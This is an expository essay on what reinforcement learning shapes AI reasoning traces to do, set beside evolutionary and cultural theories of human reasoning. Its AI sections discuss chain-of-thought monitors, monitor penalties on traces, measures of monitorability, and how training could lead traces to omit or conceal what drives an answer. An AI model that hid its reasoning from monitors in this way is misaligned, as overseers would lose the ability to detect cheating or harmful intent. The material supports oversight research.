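# What reinforcement learning makes AI reasoning traces for, compared with the shaping of human reasoning

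## What a reasoning trace is and how reward reaches it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Given a mathematics problem, it may write pages of algebra, with false starts and checks, before it states the result, whereas an older chatbot would answer at once. This working is called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and other leading developers followed. Developers build these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

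Users and safety researchers read traces to try to learn why a model did what it did. Whether they can depends on how training has shaped the trace, which may be a working part of the computation, a justification for a choice already made, or text that hides what drives the answer. Psychologists and philosophers have asked much the same question about the reasons people give, and their explanations appeal to the pressures that shaped human reasoning: evolution, culture and the need to answer to others. The corresponding pressure on models is reward, and the route from a reward to the words of a trace is short enough to follow step by step.

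### Prompt, trace and answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Call the prompt x, the trace z and the answer y. The probability of one complete sample is then

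P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The factor P(z | x) is the probability that the model writes trace z for prompt x, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that it then gives answer y. The trace can affect the answer because the second factor is conditioned on z. But if P(y | x, z) stays about the same whatever z contains, the trace has little effect on the answer, however sensible it looks.

The same network produces the reasoning trace and the answer, token by token. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) separated them with a template that told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. But training treats the two differently. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the trace to a latent variable, an intermediate quantity that training shapes only through the results it leads to. That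 comparison holds as long as the reward depends on the answer alone.

### One number for a whole attempt

The method behind DeepSeek's models, and behind many of the academic experiments on traces, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each question the model makes a group of attempts, 64 in their own training run and 16 in that of DeepSeek-R1. Each attempt i receives a reward r. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

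advantage of attempt i = (r of attempt i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the task is to write 16/64 in lowest terms, and an automatic checker gives 1 for the answer 1/4 and 0 for anything else. Four attempts might go as follows.

| Attempt | Working in the trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
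| 2 | Strikes out the digit 6 in both numbers | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Halves both numbers, taking half of 64 to be 31 | 8/31 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Divides both numbers by 4, correctly, and stops | 4/16 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Some implementations divide by the number of attempts minus one when computing the standard deviation, which would give about ±0.87; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.) The algorithm then changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its probabilities. It makes every token of attempts 1 and 2 somewhat more probable in its context, and every token of attempts 3 and 4 somewhat less. A clip and a penalty keep the change small. The clip limits how far a token's probability can move in one update before further movement stops improving the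 training objective, and the penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

The algorithm applies one number to the whole attempt, trace and answer together. Attempt 2 relies on a mistake that happens to give the right answer for 16/64, yet it gains as much as attempt 1. Attempt 4 loses as much as attempt 3, even though it contains no false step. The algorithm cannot tell which tokens contributed to the result.

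Training on many questions does make the blunder less common, because striking out a shared digit gives the wrong value for nearly every other fraction. Outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final answer or result, therefore selects against false steps, but only as often as they produce false answers. It does not penalize including a false step or leaving out a true statement if doing so never changes the answer.

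Three details of the arithmetic affect which traces gain most. If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which *RePO* (2025) counts as a weakness of the method on questions that are far too easy or far too hard. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. With one success in sixteen attempts, the successful attempt has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so a lucky guess on a hard question is among the most strongly reinforced outputs. In the formula of Shao and colleagues, each token is weighted by the attempt's advantage divided by the attempt's length, so a long failure pushes down each of its tokens less than a short failure does.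 *OR Else* credits a later variant, Dr. GRPO, with identifying and correcting a bias towards longer responses. Because of that bias, traces may grow during training even if the model has not found longer thinking useful.

### Four pressures and what each depends on

Developers can make the reward depend on more than the answer. Most of the schemes in use fit one formula:

R = outcome(x, y) + a × process(x, z) − b × length(z) − c × monitor(x, z)

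The developer chooses the weights a, b and c, and setting one of them to zero switches that pressure off.

The outcome reward depends on y, for example on whether the number matches the reference or the program passes its tests. In a task with tools, it depends on the state of the files or website after the model has acted. The reward does not restrict what the trace contains.

A process reward depends on the steps in z. Shao and colleagues describe a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step, the algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. For example, if two attempts each reach the right answer in two steps, and the steps score 1 and 1 in the first attempt and 0 and 1 in the second, the normalised scores are +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58. Tokens in the second attempt's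 incorrect first step get an advantage of −1.15, while tokens in its correct second step get +0.58. Under outcome reward alone, both attempts would have earned 1 and neither would have changed the model. A process reward can therefore penalise the blunder in the fraction example, provided the scoring model gives that step a low score.

A length penalty depends on z only through its number of tokens, so it penalizes a token used for a check as much as a token used for padding.

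With a monitor penalty, a person or a model reads z and judges it, typically on whether it shows an intention to cheat or to cause harm. The monitor may also see the answer. A bad judgment lowers the reward, so the wording of the trace can now lower the reward even when the answer stays the same.

Real training runs mix these. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental model in the DeepSeek-AI paper, comes close to a pure case of outcome reward, since its score was correctness plus an equally weighted bonus for putting the tags in place. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used the same two rewards but gave the format bonus a tenth of the weight. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so for the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. This is a crude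 process reward. They also trained a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe and used it to score the entire response, including the trace, which amounts to a monitor penalty. For helpfulness they scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. They used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, but the released model's traces still reflect more than outcome reward.

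A reward can change parts of a sample that it doesn't depend on. Scoring only the summary still changes the probability of every token in the trace before it, because every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. Korbak and colleagues describe another way reward can affect the trace. The same weights write both trace and answer, so training that makes answers look agreeable may make traces look agreeable too, even if no grader reads the traces.

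### What a trace could be for

When we ask what reinforcement learning makes traces for, we use "for" in a sense that philosophers of biology have worked out with some care. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Larry Wright argued in the 1970s that pumping is its function because pumping explains why hearts are there. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a related historical definition, in which a thing's function is the effect for which selection kept things of its kind. One of Millikan's main reasons is that a malformed heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function, which is hard to explain if functions depend only on present abilities. Robert Cummins used a rival sense, in which a part's function is whatever it now contributes to the working of the larger system. Millikan calls that sense equally legitimate and asks only that people keep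 the two apart.

The historical sense of function applies fairly well to training. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, extends it beyond biology's usual cases by defining a trait's function as an activity that caused the trait to persist or reproduce better than others within a population whose members affect one another's chances. Attempts in a GRPO group meet this condition because each attempt's advantage depends on the rewards of the others. One mismatch is that the attempts disappear after the update, while the model's tendency to write traces of that kind persists. Functions therefore belong to these tendencies and not to individual texts.

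This sense of function also distinguishes what selection favoured from what merely accompanied it. If both successful attempts at 16/64 opened with "Let me see", those words became more likely too. Across many groups, words that make no difference appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the increases and decreases in their probability cancel out, unless the words regularly appear alongside something that does help. Much of a trace's style predates the reinforcement learning. The model first learned to imitate human writing, and a phrase may survive from that training without having any function in the trace.

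There are three serious candidates for the trace's function. The first is computation, meaning that reward selects for the trace because writing it makes the right answer more likely. For hard tasks, a theoretical argument supports this, based on how many steps a network can carry out in sequence without writing anything down. The supporting observation is that the answer goes wrong when an experimenter removes or corrupts the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict version of this test, counting a trace as necessary when the model, made to answer at once, gives the target answer with a probability below 0.01. Even then, the model may need only part of the trace to reach the answer. In the paper's example, a model diagnosing a patient needs written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units,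 but it can account for the patient's age in a single pass through the network, without a written step.

A trace serves as justification if the model reaches its answer in some other way and uses the trace to make a case for it. According to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory, human reasoning evolved in large part to produce reasons that convince others. The signs of justification in a model would be that it gives the same answer without a trace, that editing the trace doesn't change the answer, and that the trace supports a different answer when the prompt suggests one. These signs show what the trace does now. Justification is its function in the historical sense only if some reward also depended on how convincing the trace was. Pure outcome reward doesn't depend on that, so a trace that only justifies would then more likely be left over from imitating people who justify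 themselves.

Concealment, the remaining candidate, takes the most evidence to establish, because a trace can omit something without hiding it. Bürger and colleagues found that on a hard medical-diagnosis task the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which a trace was necessary, and that the traces almost never mentioned this influence. The experiment did not penalise mentioning it, so the finding establishes omission but not the reason for it. A test for concealment would compare two training runs, one with a penalty on traces that reveal some behaviour and one without. If the behaviour persists under the penalty but the traces stop revealing it, selection has favoured hiding it. More than one candidate can also be true at once, since the necessary traces in the medical task helped produce the diagnosis and also omitted one of its causes.

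### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

Researchers describe traces by three properties that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) count a step as faithful only if the network's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can measure faithfulness directly, since nobody can yet interpret a network's internal computation fully enough to compare it with the text.

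Legibility is how well a human reader can understand the trace. Emmons and colleagues have a language model grade it from 0 (gibberish, or a language other than the prompt's) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A confused or uninformative trace can still score 4, and the score does not measure faithfulness. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer. A trace in the wrong language can have full coverage. On correct answers to hard questions, all five models they graded reached at least 97% of the maximum for legibility, so gibberish was rare in these traces.

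Bürger and colleagues, following Guan and colleagues, define monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's ...". The property might be that the model cheated on a test, or that a hint in the prompt changed its answer. Xiong and colleagues instead treat monitorability as a quality of the model alone and include faithfulness in their description of it, although they compute their score from a monitor's verdicts. Li and colleagues argue that it always depends on the monitor, and one of their case studies strongly supports this. They asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade another model's analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. Although the jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer, it graded only 42% of one model's analyses correctly, where always guessing the most common grade would have scored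 53%. Human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well. In a second study, a monitor correctly identified the answers that an appeal to authority had changed, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was no evidence about the trace.

The common score for monitorability is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases with a given property that the monitor correctly flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly passes. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 20% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. Some authors take the square root, as *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) does for one type of test, which would turn 0.72 into 0.85, so figures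 from different papers are not always comparable.

Sensitivity is harder to measure when the property is the influence of a hint, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 10% of runs without the hint and in 50% with it. The hint then caused at least (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 80% of the hinted answers. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 60% of the hinted answers, the usual procedure divides 0.6 by 0.8, caps the result at 1 and records a sensitivity of 0.75. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Be Monitored* that this figure is only an upper bound on the rate at which the monitor catches answers the hint caused, because some of its reports may fall on answers the model would have given anyway. Their lower bound is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.5.

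The gap between the upper and lower bounds can reverse a conclusion. After Bürger and colleagues applied one of their training methods to a small model, its score on one task rose by 12.45 points when computed from the upper bound but fell by 6.22 points when computed from the lower. Specificity is hard to measure in these tests because, even when the model does not give the hinted answer, the hint may have pushed it towards some other answer. They therefore leave specificity out and report only the adjusted sensitivity.

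## Why humans reason: evolutionary theories and their evidence

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber proposed the argumentative theory, which holds that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade one another and judge one another's attempts at persuasion. A philosophical tradition going back to the ancient Greeks holds instead that people reason in order to know more and decide better. Since the 1960s, psychologists have collected much evidence that fits the traditional view poorly. Many people fail simple logical problems, look mainly for evidence on their own side, and use reasoning to defend a first impression rather than to check it. Mercier and Sperber proposed that these habits look like failures only because psychologists had assumed the wrong function for reasoning.

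They use the word "reasoning" narrowly. Someone who sees a friend's face and concludes that he is angry has made an intuitive inference, without considering the grounds for it. Reasoning begins when a person considers a conclusion together with reasons for accepting it. They use "function" in the historical sense described above for hearts, and they allow that a trait may have several functions. Human feet serve for both running and walking, but their flat stance suits walking better, so walking is their main function. Similarly, they claim that argument is the main function of reasoning, which may also have lesser ones.

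### How cautious listeners favour speakers who give reasons

The evolutionary argument starts with the problem of whether listeners can trust speakers. A deer's antlers are reliable evidence of strength because a weak deer could not spare the energy to grow them, but lying is as easy as telling the truth. If listening did people more harm than good on average, they would stop, and speakers would gain nothing from talking. Mercier and Sperber therefore suppose that listeners evolved "epistemic vigilance", a set of ways to filter what others tell them. These include judging the speaker's competence and goodwill, and checking the message against what one already believes. Children of three already judge competence in a rudimentary way, and they learn to distrust ill-meaning informants between about three and six.

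Both filters sometimes throw out messages that are true and useful. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A when Martin tells her to take line B. She may not trust him enough to change her plan. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she can see for herself why line B is better. Martin gets his message across, and Sarah gains information she would otherwise have rejected. When listeners check for coherence, speakers benefit from displaying it in arguments, and listeners then benefit from being able to tell good arguments from bad ones. Because each person gains individually, this explanation does not require selection for the good of the group.

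The theory's main predictions come from the different tasks that speakers and listeners face. A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for arguments against his own view, so he should mostly produce arguments for it. He should also be lazy, because almost any claim is open to many objections, and offering the first passable argument and answering whichever objection comes back takes less effort than preparing for all of them. A listener should be demanding enough to avoid falling for bad arguments, but objective enough to accept a strong one even when its conclusion is unwelcome. Reasoning should therefore work worst when someone with a firm opinion thinks alone, and best when people who disagree but share an interest in getting the answer right discuss it.

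In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber added a second function, self-justification. People give reasons for what they did to protect their reputations and to form expectations about one another. These reasons need not be the real causes of the action, because people choose them more for how well they justify it than for their psychological accuracy. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci objects, in *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), that the evolutionary benefit remains unclear, because reasons that may be false do not, strictly speaking, let others know what to expect.

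### The card problem, alone and in groups

Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are given the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other, and they have to say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. People tend to pick E and 4, which match the vowel and even number in the rule, and about 10% get the answer right.

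People apparently choose the 4 because their attention goes to the cards that the rule names, not because they are trying to confirm the rule. Jonathan Evans found evidence for this by adding a "not" to the rule, so that a vowel on one side meant there was *not* an even number on the other. People still chose E and 4, which was now correct. Wason and Evans concluded in the 1970s that people pick cards first and then use explicit reasoning to justify their choices.

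Groups solve the problem far more often than individuals do. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students working alone solved it, against 70% of groups that discussed it from the start and 80% of groups whose members had first tried it alone. Some of this gain would appear even if groups merely adopted the answer of a member who had already solved the problem, but a random group of five would include such a member only about 38% of the time (1 − 0.91⁵), roughly half the groups' success rate. Mercier and Sperber add that in the transcripts most members changed their minds only once someone had convinced them that their first answer was wrong. In many group experiments, no member began with the right answer, and the group assembled it from partly correct ones.

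Later studies of the card problem found smaller gains from working in groups, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another. At a solo rate of 20%, the calculation above gives 67% for groups of five, so the second result could come entirely from one member solving the problem and persuading the rest. That would still fit the argumentative theory, which requires good arguments to win even if groups don't invent them.

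Discussion may not be the only route to such gains. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced face-to-face groups with competitive auctions, in which participants had conflicting incentives. People learned to solve the card problem about as well in the auctions as they did through group interaction. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute the learning to feedback from payoffs and to the pooling of information. A large group gain therefore doesn't by itself show that exchanging arguments produced it. Better evidence comes from studies that varied how much people interacted or analysed what they said, and Mercier reports that these studies found the exchange of arguments to be critical.

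He also reports gains from discussion among five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and university students, and among French students, Japanese students and adults in a traditional Maya community. This range of ages and cultures makes it less likely that Western schooling produces the effect. But discussion does not help equally with all logical tasks. In Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso's *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, 239 Argentinian undergraduates judged whether conclusions followed from premises, either alone or in groups. The groups did better overall, but they were not significantly better at judging the invalid arguments. If discussion helps mainly because listeners catch bad arguments, one would expect it to help most with the invalid ones.

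### Reasons for one's own side

Confirmation bias, or myside bias, is the tendency to find reasons for what one already believes. Asher Koriat and colleagues (1980) showed that people do this spontaneously. They asked general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Before rating their confidence, some participants had to list reasons for their answer, some had to list reasons against it, and some listed none. Those who listed supporting reasons were as overconfident as those who listed none, which suggests that everyone was already thinking of supporting reasons. Those who listed opposing reasons were much less overconfident.

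Peter Ditto and colleagues studied the bias in people with a more personal stake in the conclusion. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for an unhealthy enzyme deficiency. When told that the test often gave false positives, those with a bad result used this information to dismiss the test, while those with a good result gave the information little weight. Participants with a bad result also listed more events in their medical history that might have affected the test. Mercier and Sperber point out that this goes beyond wishful thinking, since the participants looked for reasons to challenge the result rather than simply ignoring it.

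A common explanation for myside bias is that working memory is too limited for people to consider both sides. Erica Dawson and colleagues (2002) found evidence against this with a version of the card problem that replaced the letters and numbers with a rule that all members of some group had a certain trait. When the trait was an unflattering stereotype, participants who belonged to the group had a motive to prove the rule wrong, and over half of them chose the right cards. In every other set of participants, fewer than 20% did. The logic was equally demanding for everyone, so the difference probably came from what they wanted to find.

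The laziness shows up in easier problems too. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked what the ball costs. Most immediately answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Checking takes one addition, yet most people working alone find some support for their first answer and stop.

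### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) directly compared how people produce arguments with how they evaluate them, by having the same person judge the same argument both as her own and as someone else's. Participants solved a series of reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated what they took to be other people's arguments about the same problems. On one problem, the argument attributed to another participant was their own.

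Among the participants who did not notice, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% in the second. They rejected it more often when their original answer had been invalid than when it had been valid. If they had judged arguments only by whether they seemed to be their own, they would have rejected good and bad ones alike. Business Insider reported that the share of these participants with the right answer rose from 41% to 62% in one experiment and from 43% to 64% in the other.

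One weakness of the study is that the researchers excluded about half of the participants, who said afterwards that they had spotted the trick, according to Discover's article on *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Those participants tended to have done well on the problems, so the percentages describe the half that reasoned less well and perhaps paid less attention to their own answers. People who hadn't thought much about an argument the first time could easily find fault with it on a second look. Still, they might not have done so if they had believed the argument was their own, and most participants who got a chance to revise their answers didn't change them.

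Other experiments seem to contradict the prediction that people judge arguments objectively. Charles Lord and colleagues (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with nearly identical methods, one finding that executions deter crime and the other that they don't. Each side rated the study that contradicted its view as much worse conducted. Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants already had an opinion and were mostly producing counterarguments, even though the experimenters had asked them to evaluate the studies. They cite evidence that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with and use the time to look for flaws.

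This reply is plausible, but if unbiased judgement counts as evaluation and biased judgement counts as hidden production, almost no result could refute the prediction. The theory needs a way to tell evaluation from hidden production in advance. Mercier himself lists as an open question whether prior belief or trust in the source biases the first evaluation of an argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a more direct test, in which people received equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments. This tests bias from distrust, but not how far a person's own commitment to the opposite conclusion biases their judgement.

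### Moral judgement and the search for reasons

Jonathan Haidt had already applied a similar idea to morality in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), which Mercier and Sperber cite as closely related to their theory. In his social intuitionist model, a person hears of an act and feels at once that it is wrong. Reasoning usually comes afterwards, when the person needs to explain the judgement to somebody else. Haidt compared the usual moral reasoner to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. Hearing the explanation, or just knowing that friends disapprove, may trigger new intuitions in the listener. Haidt allowed that people can also reason their way to a moral judgement, or change their own intuition by thinking in private, but he thought both were uncommon.

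Haidt's best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which someone holds on to a moral judgement after running out of reasons for it. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students about several stories. In one, an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students called this wrong and mentioned birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many gave up those reasons but kept the judgement. Some said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why.

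Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this reading in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), arguing that the students may have had good reasons that the interviewer had refused to accept. Many people do not believe that such an affair would be harmless merely because a story says so. Others think that incest is wrong because it violates a moral norm, even if no one gets hurt. When Royzman and colleagues set aside participants who endorsed either of these reasons, almost no dumbfounding remained.

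Cillian McHugh and colleagues answered in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020) that agreeing with a reason an experimenter offers is weak evidence that the reason produced the judgement. They also checked whether participants mentioned the reason unprompted and applied it consistently to other cases. Few participants met all three criteria when the reason was harm, and some dumbfounding reappeared under this stricter test. The dispute is now about what makes a reason someone's real reason. Interviews cannot easily settle this, because a person who was moved by the risk of harm and a person who adopted that reason afterwards may give the same answer.

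Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2008) avoided this difficulty in an experiment by interfering with participants' reasoning. Participants could assign themselves a short, pleasant task and leave a long, hard one to somebody else, and they then rated how fair they had been. They rated themselves as fairer than the people left with the hard task rated them. The gap disappeared when participants had to keep their minds on another task while making the ratings. Participants seem to have recognised the unfairness intuitively and needed time to reason before they could excuse it.

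### Is reasoning also for thinking?

In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, a commentary published alongside the 2011 article, Evans agrees that people often build arguments for answers they reached by intuition, and that reasoning may have evolved for argument. But he thinks it was later "exapted" (it arose for one use and came to serve another). People can now use it to imagine the consequences of acts that nobody has tried. His example is politicians who have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the catastrophe. Learning from past successes would not help in such a case. He also notes that people with higher general intelligence and working memory capacity tend to do better on unfamiliar problems, as one would expect if they were working the answers out. Even in the card problem, recent evidence suggests that people who can't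 find a justification for an intuitive choice may withhold it.

Wim De Neys, another commentator, draws on response times and brain activity. People take longer to respond when a believable conclusion conflicts with logic than when the two agree, and brain areas that detect conflict become active even when people give the wrong answer. Since they have no one to persuade in these tasks, the results suggest that people are somewhat sensitive to logical norms when they think alone. The results don't show that people use this sensitivity to correct themselves.

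Mercier and Sperber allow that reasoning can help individuals, and that this help may even be a function. They maintain that argument is the main function because it best explains reasoning's flaws, and they doubt that any feature of reasoning is specially suited to foresight, which they credit to imagination and simulation. The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Under the historical definition, planning is also a function of reasoning if selection has maintained reasoning partly because it helps people plan, even if reasoning arose for argument. The two sides still disagree about how much each use contributed to survival and reproduction, which none of these experiments measures.

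Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran offer a different combination, based on the work of the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. They suggest that solitary reasoning is a conversation people have learned to hold with themselves, and that its purpose is to reach good conclusions. They also see a tension in the rival account, because if reasoning exists to persuade, debate should make people better at defending their positions, yet people in the successful groups give theirs up. Mercier and Sperber reply that listeners reason as well as speakers, and that selection would favour listeners who change their minds for good reasons. They also argue that the dialogue-like structure of reasoning supports their own account. Computer scientists don't usually make programs argue with themselves to solve reasoning problems, so an ability that evolved for private thinking would have had little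 need of that structure.

### Why push one's own beliefs on others?

Dogramaci mainly objects to explaining myside bias by the benefits of persuasion. He can see why speakers would benefit from making others believe whatever suits the speaker. But myside bias leads people to argue for what they themselves believe, and it is not obvious that spreading those beliefs benefits them. Someone who convinces others of where to find food may end up with more food if the others share it, or less if the others eat it first.

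He considers three cases. In the first, two people have the same evidence about tomorrow's weather and disagree. The speaker is as likely as the listener to have misjudged it, so pushing his own view gains him nothing on average. In the second, the speaker has extra evidence and knows it, so he can present it without needing a bias. In the third, the speaker has extra evidence but doesn't know it. Always defending his own view helps him then, but it hurts him just as often, when the listener knows more.

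Mercier, who read a draft, answered that it may be best for each side to start by assuming it is right and let listeners judge objectively what is true. Dogramaci is not convinced that this works better than being ready to give way when others disagree. The book defends this division of labour with the example of two engineers choosing between a suspension bridge and a cantilever bridge. If each makes the case for one design, together they cover the arguments with half the work. Dogramaci grants that this could save effort where arguments are hard to find, as in engineering or mathematical proof. He says that in everyday matters the relevant considerations are usually easy to find, and that when people miss them, the cause is often myside bias itself.

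The objection is stronger for beliefs about matters of fact than for disputes about what to do. In another of Mercier's examples, Sarah wants to rent a flat in Soho and Martin wants one in Brooklyn, where the rent is lower and his commute would be shorter. Martin gains if he persuades her. Mercier and Sperber observe that most everyday arguments are about local questions like this, though some, such as who left the door open, are questions of fact. If selection acted mainly on arguments over shared plans, a bias towards one's own side could have evolved in those arguments and spread to factual ones, where it is less useful. That would answer Dogramaci's objection, but nobody has shown that it happened.

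### Rationalisation as a source of information

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that made-up reasons can be useful even if they persuade no one. In *Rationalization is rational* (2019), he describes rationalisation as a process in which a person acts, concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and then often adopts them. The story is wrong about what caused the act, but it can still be useful because habits, instincts and social norms often contain good information in a form that deliberate reasoning can't use.

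Suppose a woman began taking the long road home years ago because the short one used to flood. She has forgotten the reason and now takes the long road by habit. When she wonders why she goes that way, she decides that the short road must be unreliable after rain. That belief did not guide her driving, but it happens to be true, and she can use it the next time she plans a journey or gives directions. Cushman calls the general process representational exchange, the transfer of information between the systems that guide behaviour. The benefit depends on whether the habit was sensible. If she had started taking the long road by accident, the same process would give her a false belief about the short one.

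Cushman's account and the argumentative theory can both explain why people invent reasons, but they imply different things about when people do so. If rationalisation serves mainly to pass information within one mind, people should rationalise, and adopt the reasons they invent, even when they will never have to explain themselves. If it serves mainly to prepare for challenges, people should do it more when they expect to answer to someone, and experiments on accountability are relevant to this prediction. The two benefits are compatible, since a reason that a person first invented for an audience could improve their own later decisions.

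### What present behaviour can show about an evolved function

Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that evolutionary explanations risk becoming stories that fit any finding. To guard against this, they look for signatures, features of reasoning that one function predicts and others do not. Experiments have found some good ones: people find reasons for their own side more readily than reasons against it, they can look for counterevidence when they dislike a claim, and discussion often improves their answers. The first two findings together are hard to explain if reasoning evolved solely to correct individual intuitions, because people seem able to look for counterevidence but fail to do so where it would correct them.

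But the predictions are not always precise enough to test. Mercier and Sperber predict that genuine confirmation bias will occur only in argumentative situations. Later in the same article, they say that finding the bias only in such situations would count against the theory. Both statements can be true if solitary thinking counts as argumentative whenever a person anticipates a challenge, but then it is hard to name a case of solitary reasoning that the prediction would not cover.

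Experiments show how people, mostly students, reason now. Even if the results fit a theory perfectly, they may also fit other accounts of how reasoning evolved. For example, Jean-Louis Dessalles thinks that people evolved to argue to show off their skill at detecting lies and errors. Mercier and Sperber reply that someone who wanted to impress would take more trouble over their arguments than most people do. That is a reasonable inference from present behaviour, but they note that there can hardly be any archaeological evidence of early argument. Anthropologists have seen people argue in small-scale societies, which makes an early origin plausible but doesn't establish a date.

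The experiments also do not separate what people inherit from what they learn. Some researchers regard argument skills as cultural tools that each generation learns from the last. Children argue from about the age of two, but by then they have heard a lot of arguing. If a child learned to defend her own claims and attack other people's because that worked in family quarrels, she would later show the same biases in experiments as someone who had inherited them.

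## How culture and accountability shape human reasoning

Children learn language from the people around them, and may also learn to reason from them, by being drawn into questions and arguments. Lev Vygotsky's *Thought and Language* (1934) gives the best-known account of how this could happen.

### Reasoning as talk turned inward

Young children often talk aloud to nobody in particular while they play. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget regarded this as immature conversation that disappears once children learn to take a listener's point of view. Vygotsky thought it turned into the silent inner speech that adults use to plan and solve problems. To test this, he and his colleagues put obstacles in children's way, such as a missing pencil when a child wanted to draw. The children then talked to themselves nearly twice as much. One child wondered aloud where the blue pencil was, then decided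 to use a red one and darken it with water.

Vygotsky found that children talked to themselves more when they had a problem to solve. The solution appeared in the talk, so it probably helped with the task. But he also found that children talked to themselves less among deaf children or children who spoke a foreign language. The talk apparently helped a child think, but it also depended on a sense that somebody might understand it. He concluded that the higher mental abilities appear first between people and only later within one person. Piaget had once held a similar view. Mercier (2025) points out in *Reasoning and Argumentation* that Piaget wrote in 1928 that logical reasoning is "an argument which we have with ourselves", though his later work leaned towards an individualist view.

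In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes extends the idea of learned thinking, using reading as her model case. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a mechanism for reading, yet practised readers recognise print automatically and with a specialised area of the brain. People can therefore acquire new mental mechanisms from others, as well as new things to think about. Heyes argues that imitation, language and the understanding of other minds also develop this way, from an inherited base of general learning ability, tolerance of other people and attention to faces and voices. Explicit reasoning is another natural candidate. It could still have a function in the historical sense, but the selection would have been cultural, with people copying some ways of reasoning more than others.

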